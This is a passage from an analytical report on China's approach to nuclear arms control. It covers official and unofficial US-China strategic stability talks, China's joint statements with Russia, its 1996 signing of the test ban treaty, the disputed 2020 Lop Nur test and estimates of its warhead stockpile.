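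Unofficial contact has continued in other forms. Academics from both countries met in Beijing in autumn 2019. The scientists' dialogue that produced the 2008 glossary began in 1988 and was still going in 2020. The crisis simulation that Michael Swaine described in 2026 suggests that such exercises can still uncover dangerous misunderstandings.

### The official record before 2026

Washington began seeking official talks before the unofficial series started. Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but China was then reluctant to hold it. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in 1998 amid American allegations of Chinese spying. Chinese experts later cited the episode as proof that technical cooperation can backfire when leaders do not trust each other.

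In 2006 President George W. Bush suggested to President Hu Jintao that the commander of China's missile force visit his American counterpart and begin a dialogue. No lasting dialogue between the commanders followed, but the two defence ministries held a seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon in April 2008 and agreed to meet again. After the United States approved arms sales to Taiwan later that year, China suspended military exchanges, and the second session never took place.

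The Obama administration tried harder, inviting China's views before its 2010 nuclear posture review and offering an official briefing afterwards. Beijing declined both. The administration then proposed a sustained, high-level dialogue on strategic stability, and by 2013 had waited two years for an answer. Relations improved in June that year, when Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands in California. Many Chinese participants in the unofficial talks said they would recommend accepting the offer. Roberts describes the experts' advice as apparently unanimous, but the Communist Party rejected it. One expert later said that Beijing "was not listening to us".

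The Chinese gave various reasons over the years for declining official talks. They did not want nuclear weapons to dominate the relationship, as they had between Washington and Moscow. They expected the Americans to press for figures that China would not provide, and they saw little sense in discussing stability between such unequal arsenals. Some blamed the Obama administration for never precisely defining "strategic stability". Most often they said that conditions were not "ripe", without explaining what would make them so.

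China declined to follow up the November 2023 meeting, as it had the one in 2008, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

### From quiet contacts to Shenzhen

In September 2026, American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had been quietly talking with Beijing about China's growing arsenal and an alleged Chinese nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association. The five recognised nuclear states then met in New York in October. France, which chairs the group, had announced in April that it would urge the others to discuss reducing strategic risks and to begin talks on strategic stability. No outcome of the meeting has been published, so the only progress is that it took place.

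Xi, Putin and Trump went further on 19 November, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where they promised in a joint statement "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The three presidents had never met as a group before. Washington had broken off stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But the statement contains no steps towards limiting weapons or managing nuclear risks.

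In his published remarks, Xi repeated that the world should eventually ban and destroy all nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association points out that he did not repeat China's condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. China had changed this condition several times since 1982, when it asked the superpowers to halve their arsenals. In 1988 it asked for further "drastic reductions", and in 1995 it added that they must give up missile defences and tactical nuclear weapons and join a no-first-use pledge.

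The omission may mean very little. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would cut his own by 2,000. He called that "a hard thing". If his account is accurate, Beijing still wants American cuts, but now names a figure and asks for less than before. A cut of 2,000 would leave the United States with at least 3,000 warheads, about five times China's present total and far above the equal level that Fu Cong named in 2020. But Trump's account is imprecise and second-hand, and China has not confirmed it.

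Including Russia may also make it easier for China to talk. Some Chinese participants in the unofficial series thought that concessions on transparency would do Beijing less political harm at home if it made them in three-way negotiations, because it would not seem to be giving in to American pressure. But the dialogue could now stall over Ukraine as well as Taiwan.

### Weakness, culture or politics

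China was generally willing to talk as long as it revealed little, as one would expect if it avoided official talks because it was weak. Chinese participants also said that Russia could accept inspections because it had as many weapons as the United States. But weakness does not explain why Beijing turned down official briefings on THAAD and the 2010 posture review, since listening would have revealed no Chinese secrets. It may have feared that accepting a briefing would lead to demands that it give one in return.

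The cultural explanation correctly predicted that understanding would improve slowly, whether relations were good or bad. Until 2018, Chinese hosts rarely cancelled or postponed a meeting, even after arms sales to Taiwan. But China's leaders still refused official talks after Chinese experts had accepted the American idea of strategic stability and recommended such talks, which suggests that different ways of thinking were not the main obstacle.

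That refusal and the collapse of official talks in 2008 and 2024, both times over Taiwan, are the best evidence for the political explanation. The hardest fact to reconcile with it is that Beijing also said no in 2013, when relations were good. Zhao could answer that Washington had not met China's political conditions even then. Santoro and Gromoll report that in the talks after Sunnylands, the "mutual respect" China wanted turned out to mean American acceptance of a Chinese sphere of influence in Asia.

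The Shenzhen dialogue could be a better test, because Trump has been holding back a large arms package for Taiwan. If he approves it and China keeps attending, politics will look less important than it has so far. If relations stay good and China attends but still refuses to discuss numbers, China's weakness will look like the stronger reason.

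## China's joint statements with Russia on strategic stability

China and the United States may have failed to agree on strategic stability because the subject is difficult for Beijing, or because Washington is a difficult partner. China's dealings with Russia help distinguish these explanations, because Russia also has far more warheads than China but is friendlier to it. China and Russia issued joint statements on strategic stability in June 2016, June 2019 and May 2025, and returned to the subject in a broader statement in May 2026.

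### The definition of 2016

Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin signed the first joint statement in Beijing on 25 June 2016. In the official text, published in the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 July 2016 from the Representatives of China and the Russian Federation* (2016), they define strategic stability as a condition of international relations with both political and military parts. They object that other countries usually treat it as a purely military concept about nuclear weapons.

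China and Russia have jointly said that every state and alliance should obey international law on the use of force, respect other countries' legitimate interests in regional disputes and stay out of their internal politics. They also said that every state should keep its forces at the minimum its security requires and avoid any military build-up or alliance expansion that others would see as a threat requiring a response.

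This last requirement is close to arms-race stability, except that it covers alliances as well as weapons. NATO could upset strategic stability in this sense by admitting a new member, even if it moved no missiles. The definition leaves out crisis stability. It also leaves out survivable forces and mutual vulnerability, which are central to how most Chinese nuclear specialists use the term.

The definition is a poor test of behaviour because each government decides for itself the minimum forces it needs. China describes its own nuclear arsenal in almost the same words, and Russia could accept the definition while keeping thousands of warheads. Both countries have since acted in ways that seem to violate it. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and China has built hundreds of missile silos that the United States considers threatening. Russia and China would answer that the United States upset the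 balance first.

### What changed from one statement to the next

In their 2016 joint statement, Xi and Putin complained mainly about missile defence, without naming the United States. They objected to Aegis Ashore (a land-based version of an American naval system) in Europe and to the planned deployment of THAAD in South Korea. They also criticised Prompt Global Strike, an American programme to develop conventional weapons that could hit distant targets within about an hour, and warned against weapons in space.

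Xi and Putin named the United States in their 2019 statement, which the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2019) reproduces. They reaffirmed the principles of their 2016 statement but concentrated on treaties. Washington had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Xi and Putin warned that New START might lapse too, ending "mutual supervision and transparency" between the two largest nuclear powers. China had never joined the INF Treaty, had built many missiles of the kind it banned, and accepted no such supervision.

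*Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, describes much more fully than earlier statements how the United States might escape retaliation, though it contains no new definition of strategic stability. In this account, Washington and its allies would place missiles within minutes' flight of a rival's territory and use precise conventional weapons, perhaps together with nuclear ones, to destroy most of the rival's nuclear force and its command posts. Missile defences would intercept the remaining missiles.

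China and Russia called the link between offensive and defensive weapons a central principle of strategic stability, and accused the United States of rejecting this link through its Golden Dome missile defense program. The United States had acknowledged the link in the preamble to New START. China and Russia's main argument relied on the nuclear concept of stability, which they had dismissed as too narrow nine years earlier.

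The joint statements' complaint about forward-deployed missiles is more selective. It covers missiles that nuclear states deploy "outside their national territories", which exempts the large force China keeps at home. An American missile in the Philippines would count as destabilising, but a Chinese missile of the same range, based in China and aimed at the Philippines, would not.

| Statement | Meaning of strategic stability | Main complaints | What the two countries undertake |
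|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | New definition with political and military halves | Missile defences, long-range precision weapons, weapons in space, alliances | Promote a treaty against weapons in space; seek dialogue with other countries |
| June 2019 | Principles of 2016 reaffirmed | US withdrawal from the ABM and INF treaties, missile defences, nuclear weapons stationed abroad | Coordinate on the INF Treaty; work to bring the test ban treaty into force |
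| May 2025 | No new definition; emphasis on the link between offence and defence | Golden Dome, forward missiles, alliances near borders, nuclear sharing | Coordinate more closely on strategic stability; cooperate on military AI |
| May 2026 (broader statement) | Link between offence and defence repeated | Golden Dome, forward missiles, the US response to the end of New START | Respond jointly to missile deployments; extend their 2001 friendship treaty |

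The 2025 statement also omits three positions that Xi and Putin took in 2019. They had asked nuclear powers to "diminish the role of nuclear weapons in national security policy" and to bring home any nuclear weapons they kept abroad, and they had strongly supported the test ban treaty. Between 2019 and 2025, Russia announced that it was stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus, withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty and loosened its conditions for using nuclear weapons.

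China repeated that request in its own white paper six months later, so it had not changed its mind about the role of nuclear weapons. It most likely left the request out of the joint statement to suit Russia.

In a warning to Washington, China and Russia also wrote in the 2025 statement that preventing crises should take priority over attempts to "manage" confrontation, and that efforts to reduce nuclear risks cannot last if some countries encroach on the core interests of others. Hotlines and launch notices are ways of managing confrontation, so this passage supports Tong Zhao's view that Beijing wants political problems settled first. But Moscow had its own reasons to write it, since it was demanding the same over Ukraine.

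Xi and Putin issued the statement of May 2026 six days after Xi and Trump had met in Beijing and adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability". The Star's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US* (2026) reports that they condemned Golden Dome as a threat to global strategic stability and called American nuclear policy "irresponsible". Xi was using the term here for the nuclear balance, whereas with Trump he had used it for the whole US-China relationship. China has never offered to observe New START's main limits itself, but in the statement it praised Russia's offer to keep observing them, according to Friends of Socialist China's unofficial English summary, *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*.

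### First use

None of the three joint statements on strategic stability addresses the sharpest disagreement between Chinese and Russian nuclear policy, which is over first use. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, while Russia's November 2024 doctrine allows their use in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Russia's previous doctrine, from 2020, allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state.

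Under the newer wording, a Ukrainian attempt to retake the parts of Ukraine that Russia claims as its own could, on paper, meet the condition for nuclear use. A nuclear threat on those terms is very close to what Chinese scholars such as Li Bin call coercion. If Beijing applied its objection to first use consistently, it would object to Russia's doctrine at least as strongly as to America's.

China has said little about Russia's nuclear threats, but in November 2022 Xi told the German chancellor that countries should oppose the use or threat of nuclear weapons, which many people took as a message to Moscow. China also restated its own policy of no first use in a meeting with Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, according to the Chinese foreign ministry. When the two governments condemned first strikes in their 2025 statement, however, they meant Western attacks with precise conventional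 weapons, either alone or combined with nuclear weapons.

China and Russia promised in 1994 not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. They repeated that promise in their 2001 friendship treaty, along with a promise not to aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Xi and Putin agreed in May 2026 to extend the treaty. Xinhua's *Joint Communiqué of the 31st Regular Meeting between Chinese and Russian Heads of Government* (2026) says that under the treaty neither country may use or threaten force against the other, and that the relationship is not an alliance.

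Russia's promise gives China much of what it has sought from the United States. Russia could make the promise more easily than the United States could, because Russia has no ally like Japan to reassure. The promise is no easier to verify than the pledge the United States has refused to give.

### Limits and launch notices

In the joint statements, neither China nor Russia accepts any limit on its nuclear forces towards the other. The statements do not provide for inspections or exchanges of warhead numbers. Most of the two countries' commitments concern other countries, such as promoting a draft treaty that would ban weapons in orbit and pledging not to be the first to put them there.

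Beyond their joint statements, China and Russia agreed in October 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, and in December 2020 they extended the agreement for ten years. The United States has no standing rule of this kind with China, which treats notifying Washington as a gesture of goodwill.

The launch notification agreement does not require a shared theory of stability. Washington and Moscow reached a similar one in 1988, while they were still rivals. China and Russia also have a practical reason to notify each other, because they share a long border and a missile test near it could look like the start of an attack. China accepted this obligation when its arsenal was much smaller than it is now, so weakness alone does not explain why it has not accepted a similar one towards the United States.

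In 1997 China agreed with Russia and three Central Asian states to limit the conventional forces each could keep near their borders, with inspections to check compliance.

Nuclear cooperation has gone beyond notices. Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a system for detecting missile attacks. Such a system would make Chinese forces harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but it would also help China adopt launch on warning, a capability Russia has long had. This help is perhaps the best sign that the two militaries have similar ideas about survival, and it does not depend on the joint statements.

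### A common concept or a shared complaint?

The argument that China and Russia really share a concept of strategic stability rests partly on history. In *On the Sino-Russian Joint Statement on Strategic Stability*, a commentary from a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, Yamaguchi (2025) finds that the two countries have offered an alternative to the American focus on crisis stability and arms-race stability. Yamaguchi also sees a resemblance between China's emphasis on politics and the old Soviet approach. If that is right, China and Russia may have held the broad meaning independently, rather than Russia borrowing it from China in 2016.

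For ten years, China and Russia have consistently argued that missile defence threatens a country's ability to retaliate and that nobody can judge the nuclear balance without counting conventional weapons and defences. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, described the 2016 statement as a coordinated position that treats strategic stability as more than a military matter.

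But the same analysis also argues that both countries take this position because they rely on nuclear weapons for their security, and that they will answer American proposals for nuclear reductions by insisting on wider talks that include conventional weapons. Under the 2016 definition, a government that wanted to avoid nuclear limits could cite almost any dispute to justify delay.

The joint statements condemn only other countries' missile defence and anti-satellite programmes, which also suggests a complaint more than a doctrine. Russia has kept missile interceptors around Moscow since Soviet times, and China has tested its own. Both have destroyed satellites with missiles fired from the ground, and their draft space treaty would let them keep such missiles. A common doctrine would have to explain when these defences and anti-satellite weapons are acceptable.

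The statements also have a public-relations purpose. In *Working Together to Maintain Global Strategic Stability*, Zhang, then China's assistant foreign minister, defended the 2019 statement partly as a demonstration that China and Russia are responsible major countries. *A Strategic Partnership with Borders*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), finds that the security passages in Sino-Russian documents have become more specific since 2023. The 2025 documents gave special importance to military cooperation. The two countries are therefore doing more together, but this does not show that they agree on when a nuclear balance is stable.

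The evidence best supports the view that China and Russia share a fear of the United States but have not agreed on when a country may use nuclear weapons, which any full doctrine of nuclear stability would have to cover. The fear is real and fairly standard: that the United States could destroy most of their nuclear forces in a first strike and use missile defenses to stop retaliation with the rest.

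### What Shenzhen changed

The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026, which Trump joined, commits China, Russia and the United States to strategic stability, but the text published by Xinhua does not mention missile defence, alliances or weapons in space. Strategic stability is one of only four numbered points, and the others concern United Nations reform, oil products and the International Criminal Court.

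This weakens the idea of a firm Sino-Russian doctrine, but only slightly. Xi and Putin accepted the term without the link between offence and defence that they had called fundamental in 2025, but they could hardly have kept that link because Trump would not have signed a criticism of Golden Dome. Ryabkov still defended a broad view of stability the next day, saying it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons when new kinds of arms were appearing, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). He saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either with Washington alone or with China as well, but thought the summit might bring detailed discussion closer.

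The declaration fits somewhat better with the view that "strategic stability" expresses a complaint Beijing and Moscow share about Washington. Once the three leaders had removed the complaints, little remained except the undefined term, a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985, and a promise to talk. But if Beijing and Moscow used the term only to attack Washington, they would have had little reason to adopt it jointly with an American president. They evidently also find it useful as a label for great powers dealing with one another as equals.

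### Why Russia got more

If weakness explains China's nuclear policy, China should keep its nuclear secrets from Russia but join it in opposing American missile defence, and it has done both. Weakness explains China's launch notification agreement with Russia less well. Supporters of the explanation could reply that notice of a launch reveals little and that China does not expect a Russian attack. The second point is reasonable, but it implies that the effect of weakness depends on China's political relations with the other country.

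The broad 2016 definition resembles that of the "holistic" Chinese school, which gives the cultural explanation some support. But if the Soviet Union held a similar view, the idea is not distinctively Chinese. No first use is a bigger problem for this explanation. China treats it as a principle in its dealings with the West, but did not ask for it in any of the three statements on nuclear stability it signed with Russia, which rejects it as a general policy. China has kept its own pledge, so this is evidence that it is flexible about other countries' policies, not its own.

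Politics best explains why China treats Russia and the United States differently. Beijing made a standing commitment to notify Moscow of launches, and apparently dropped requests that would have embarrassed Moscow. The absence of nuclear limits between China and Russia is harder to interpret, because friendly states seldom negotiate them. Britain and France, for example, do not limit each other's arsenals. Better relations might therefore bring Washington a launch notification agreement like Moscow's, but China's record with Russia gives no reason to expect a ceiling on warheads.

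## Why China signed the test ban treaty in 1996

China has never accepted a ceiling on its warheads, but it accepted a limit on how it develops them in September 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions. The treaty sets the same rule for every country, but it favoured those that had already tested most. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, counts 1,030 tests by the United States, 715 by Russia (including the Soviet Union) and 45 by China.

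Past tests remain useful after a ban because they show which designs work and give scientists real results for checking computer models of a warhead. By signing, China agreed to stop testing with far less of this knowledge than its rivals, much as a freeze on warheads would leave it with far fewer weapons. In 1964, China had called a weaker test ban a fraud designed to preserve a monopoly.

### What the treaty forbids

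Members of the treaty promise not to carry out any nuclear explosion, for weapons or for peaceful purposes, and to prevent nuclear explosions anywhere under their control. According to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the treaty has no end date, but a member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. An international network of sensors detects explosions, and once the treaty is in force, members can request an inspection of a suspicious site.

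The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, explains that the negotiators all understood the term to mean an explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. This standard, which diplomats call "zero-yield," permits subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out.

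### What China asked for and what it gave up

In October 1993, China promised to help conclude a test ban treaty "no later than 1996", according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an account by the Chinese negotiator Zou Yunhua published by Stanford University's CISAC. China exploded a nuclear bomb at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang, the same day. Negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994.

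Each nuclear state tried to protect its own programme. The Acronym Institute, which monitored the talks, reported that France and Britain wanted to keep the right to test for safety "in exceptional circumstances". China wanted an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for jobs such as digging canals. Other governments objected that weapons designers could learn much the same things from a peaceful explosion as from a weapons test.

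France and Britain withdrew their proposal in 1995, as Rebecca Johnson recounts in her history of the talks, UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*. That made China's proposed exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions harder to defend. In June 1996 China gave it up in return for a clause allowing a conference, ten years after the treaty takes effect, to consider permitting such explosions. The clause is worth very little because the conference would have to agree unanimously. China also dropped its request for a no-first-use promise in the treaty.

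China fought harder over inspections. The United States wanted members to be able to request an inspection using data from their own satellites and sensors. China had much less of this equipment and feared that Washington would use selected intelligence, or information from spies, to get inspectors into Chinese military sites. It wanted requests to be based only on data from the shared international network. The final treaty allowed national data as well, provided that countries gathered it in keeping with international law.

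China did better on the vote needed to approve an inspection. The treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to agree, four more than a simple majority. This makes an inspection somewhat harder to obtain but does not give China a veto.

Zou writes that late in the talks China also held firm that every country able to test, including India, Israel and Pakistan, had to join before the treaty could enter into force. Russia and Britain wanted a similar rule. The negotiators settled on a list of 44 countries, all of which must ratify. India, which is on the list, then refused to sign, so the requirement has helped keep the treaty from entering into force.

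Near the end of the negotiations, the American delegate told the conference that the choice was "between this treaty and no treaty at all", according to the United Nations record. Zou gives a similar reason why China accepted a text it did not entirely like. China signed the treaty on 24 September, immediately after the United States.

### The last tests

China kept testing throughout the negotiations, while the United States, Russia and Britain observed moratoriums. Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, was visiting his Chinese counterparts at the time. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that in March 1994 Du Xiangwan, a leader of China's weapons academy, was certain that China would sign, but only after a few more tests.

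Hecker returned in October and found the academy already planning how to maintain its weapons without testing. Its scientists said they needed the remaining tests to make their warheads safer. Hecker learned only later that China had tested a bomb at Lop Nur during his visit.

That test had another purpose, according to Hui Zhang, the Harvard researcher whose findings Hecker summarises. It demonstrated the main principles of a more advanced warhead, which later allowed China to put several warheads on one missile. What the scientists had told Hecker was partly true, because the last test, on 29 July 1996, did concern safety. It used a conventional explosive that is less likely to go off by accident.

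In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Zhang (2025) counts seven tests in China's final series, one more than outsiders had known about, because China apparently set off two devices at once on 8 June 1996. This would raise China's total to 46 tests. Zhang also finds that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than some analysts had thought. If so, China gave up less by signing the treaty than its number of tests suggests.

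Within hours of the July test, China announced a moratorium on nuclear testing. According to Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing*, the government said it was acting partly in response to the demands of countries without nuclear weapons. It also said that China now had an effective force for self-defence.

### Interest, image and the specialists

The simplest explanation is that China signed once it had what it needed from testing. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) argues that China's last test series was meant to produce smaller, more powerful warheads before the ban made testing impossible. Du's remark to Hecker and the timing of the moratorium fit this explanation well.

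But this does not explain why China signed at all. If China had cared only about its weapons, it could have finished its test series and refused to sign, as India did, keeping the right to begin another series. The treaty also stopped the United States from testing, which had some value for China because it could not afford a testing race, but the Americans had far more data and better computers to help them manage without tests.

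The limit on testing also still constrains China's warhead development. The Hoover Institution cites a 2012 study for the US National Academies, which found that China was unlikely to be able to deploy strategic weapons that went beyond its past test experience without several much larger test explosions. China's new missiles therefore probably carry warheads based on what its scientists had learned by 1996.

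Alastair Iain Johnston thinks concern for China's image was decisive. He writes that Chinese leaders did not want to be seen as wrecking a treaty that most of the world supported, especially as China presented itself as a responsible power and a friend of developing countries. He found no sign that anyone had rewarded China for signing or threatened sanctions to make it sign. Zou likewise mentions a wish to "meet the trend of the modern world" and a need for peaceful surroundings in which to develop the economy.

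China's concessions are better evidence of why it signed than its official explanations, since governments like to give flattering reasons for what they do. In the last months of the negotiations, China dropped its demand that the treaty allow peaceful nuclear explosions, when holding out would have made it an obvious obstacle to an agreement. Beijing still values the credit. *Holding the line* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily on the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary, praises China's "restraint, reliability, and responsibility".

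Some scholars give more weight to a new community of Chinese arms control specialists, who had learned the subject partly from foreigners. Du, for example, had represented China at meetings of Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with nuclear risks, and knew several prominent American members. Specialists like him could tell the leadership what a test ban would require and how China could adapt to it. But China had publicly promised to work for a treaty before the negotiations began, and Du expected China to finish its tests before a ban. The specialists probably influenced the terms more than the decision to sign.

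Concern for its image best explains why China signed the treaty, since it would have had little reason to give up testing for good without pressure from other countries. The best explanation for the timing is that China wanted to finish its last tests first. Its weapons laboratories would otherwise have had much stronger grounds to object.

In March 1996 China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China signed the treaty six months later. This timing fits poorly with the argument that Beijing settles political disputes with Washington before it discusses nuclear ones. Defenders of that argument could reply that the treaty was global, and that refusing to sign would have offended many countries not involved in the Taiwan dispute.

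### Signed but not ratified

China has not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), counts 178 ratifications, but the treaty cannot take effect because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. One of them is Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The Chinese government says it has sent the treaty to its legislature, the National People's Congress. In a statement published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it promised never to become the obstacle to the treaty's entry into force. A contributor to China Daily (2014) blamed American behaviour for the delay and firmly believed that China would ratify if the United States did, though nobody can test this until the Senate acts.

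China's delay in ratifying the treaty is hard to explain if it signed to improve its image. China already says that it does not test, so ratifying before the United States would win it a good deal of praise and require it to give up little. Beijing may mainly want to avoid being the only holdout, which it is not as long as the United States has not ratified either. It may also want to keep the option of testing if Washington starts again. Either way, China's commitment is weaker than it would be if it had ratified, although its signature still carries some weight.

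### The alleged test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields of hundreds of tons of TNT. Liang describes this as the first time the United States directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for American tests. Three months earlier, President Trump had ordered the United States to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

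On 17 February, DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He later estimated the yield at 10 tons, or more if China had muffled the blast.

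Independent specialists have neither confirmed nor refuted this:

- The CTBTO recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these were far below that, so it could not determine the cause.
- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a pattern of waves that an explosion could have produced. An earthquake could have produced it too, and NORSAR had good data from only one station.
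- Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures from March 2020 and three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change at the northern tunnels, but China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or underground without leaving visible signs.
- Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, used a more sensitive method to search three days of data. It turned up 30 small events across the region, most of them probably from mining and other industry.

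DiNanno alleges that China hid its tests by "decoupling", setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the ground. Liang cites estimates that this can make a bomb look 20 to 40 times smaller in hard rock and up to 70 times smaller in salt. A signal that looks like 10 tons could therefore come from a bomb of 200 to 400 tons in hard rock. That would fit what the head of the US nuclear security agency says in Axios' *China's nuke tests "are not small," NNSA boss says* (2026), that China's tests appear to reach hundreds of tons. But decoupling is hard to do well. Kitov points out that gas can leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test, and China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock.

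The public evidence does not settle the matter, though Washington may have secret evidence that does. The American position also changed quickly. As recently as April 2025, the State Department's annual compliance report found no new problems with China's testing moratorium.

If the accusation is true, China broke a promise that much of its reputation for nuclear restraint depends on. The treaty would still have had its main effect on China. A 10-ton test could help with safety or small battlefield weapons, but a new strategic warhead would need explosions hundreds of times larger, which the monitoring network would almost certainly detect.

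### Would the two countries open their sites?

Visits could settle some of these doubts. Atwood and Winkie reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (CNN, 6 October 2026) that the Trump administration was pursuing them with Beijing. CNA's summary of the report, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), said that China had raised the idea first and that officials had discussed visiting American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. A summary by the Russian state agency Sputnik added that Washington was willing to discuss test sites too, but that China still refused talks that might limit its build-up.

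Three days later, senior Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that they had proposed visits. Someone on the Chinese side may still have mentioned them informally. The denial came a day after Yeaw repeated the 2020 accusation at an American event at the United Nations, while the five nuclear states were meeting in New York. The American mission had advertised the event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion". Chinese officials had little reason then to appear eager to open their laboratories.

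In the early 1990s, American weapons scientists visited Lop Nur, but Washington refused a return visit to its Nevada test site. That is a discouraging precedent for new exchanges. A visit now could not show what happened in 2020, but instruments placed beside future experiments could show whether they stayed below the limit. An American official offered such an arrangement in 2023. As of December 2026, neither government has announced any visits.

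### A limit without a shared doctrine

China and the United States accepted the test ban without agreeing on strategic stability, mutual vulnerability or no first use. China dropped the no-first-use clause it had sought and signed the treaty. This is good evidence that two countries can accept the same nuclear limit for different reasons, and it weakens any version of the cultural explanation that requires them to think alike first.

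China's signature is weaker evidence that the United States and China could agree to limit their arsenals. The test ban did not require China to reveal how many warheads it had or where it kept them, and sensors outside China could do most of the checking. China most stubbornly resisted provisions that might let foreigners into the country, as the asymmetry explanation would predict. Many other governments were also pressing China to sign, and it had several years to finish its tests. A bilateral ceiling on warheads would offer none of these advantages.

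Agreement on what the treaty banned mattered more than agreement on doctrine. The negotiators had a common understanding of "zero yield" but left it out of the text, and Rodgers and Bermudez now want the five nuclear states to negotiate a definition. Beijing says it observes its testing moratorium but has not said publicly what it counts as a test. Without a public definition, it is harder to establish, thirty years later, whether China has observed the moratorium.

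## China's nuclear build-up as a test of the explanations

The test ban treaty did not limit China's warhead stockpile, which has more than doubled since 2019. If weakness kept Beijing away from arms control, this growth should be making it more open about its forces and more willing to limit them. If politics was the obstacle, a larger arsenal should change little until relations with Washington improve.

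### Counting the warheads

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so every figure is an outside estimate. Hui Zhang (2026) estimates in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, now estimate 620. Kristensen and Korda (2026) give the same figure for January 2026, and about 600 for January 2025, in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

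The US Department of Defense's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), puts China's stockpile of nuclear warheads in the low 600s through 2024.

| Pentagon report | China's warheads | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | Double within ten years |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
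| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s through 2024 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The Pentagon's count for 2020 is lower than Zhang's for the year before, so some of the growth in the table may be weapons that China already had but the Pentagon had not yet counted.

The FAS researchers identify launchers from satellite photographs, parade videos, Chinese military documents and official American statements, then assume how many warheads each launcher has. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), the table that accompanies their article, assigns 409 warheads to intercontinental missiles, 100 to the regional DF-26, 72 to submarines and 20 to bombers. Another 19 are for weapons not yet in service.

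The largest assumption is that China has made 150 warheads for the missiles in its new silos. Without them the total would be about 470. Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that the forces they can see add up to the Pentagon's figure only if they assign many warheads to the silos. The Pentagon relies on secret intelligence and seldom publishes its evidence. Kristensen and Korda produce both the SIPRI estimate and much of the FAS one, so the three totals are not independent, although they agree closely.

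The Pentagon's projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by 2030 is less certain. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate from 2019 to 2023. China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 warheads a year to get from 620 to 1,000 by 2030, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 during 2025. The Pentagon reports slower production too, though it still considers China on track to reach 1,000.

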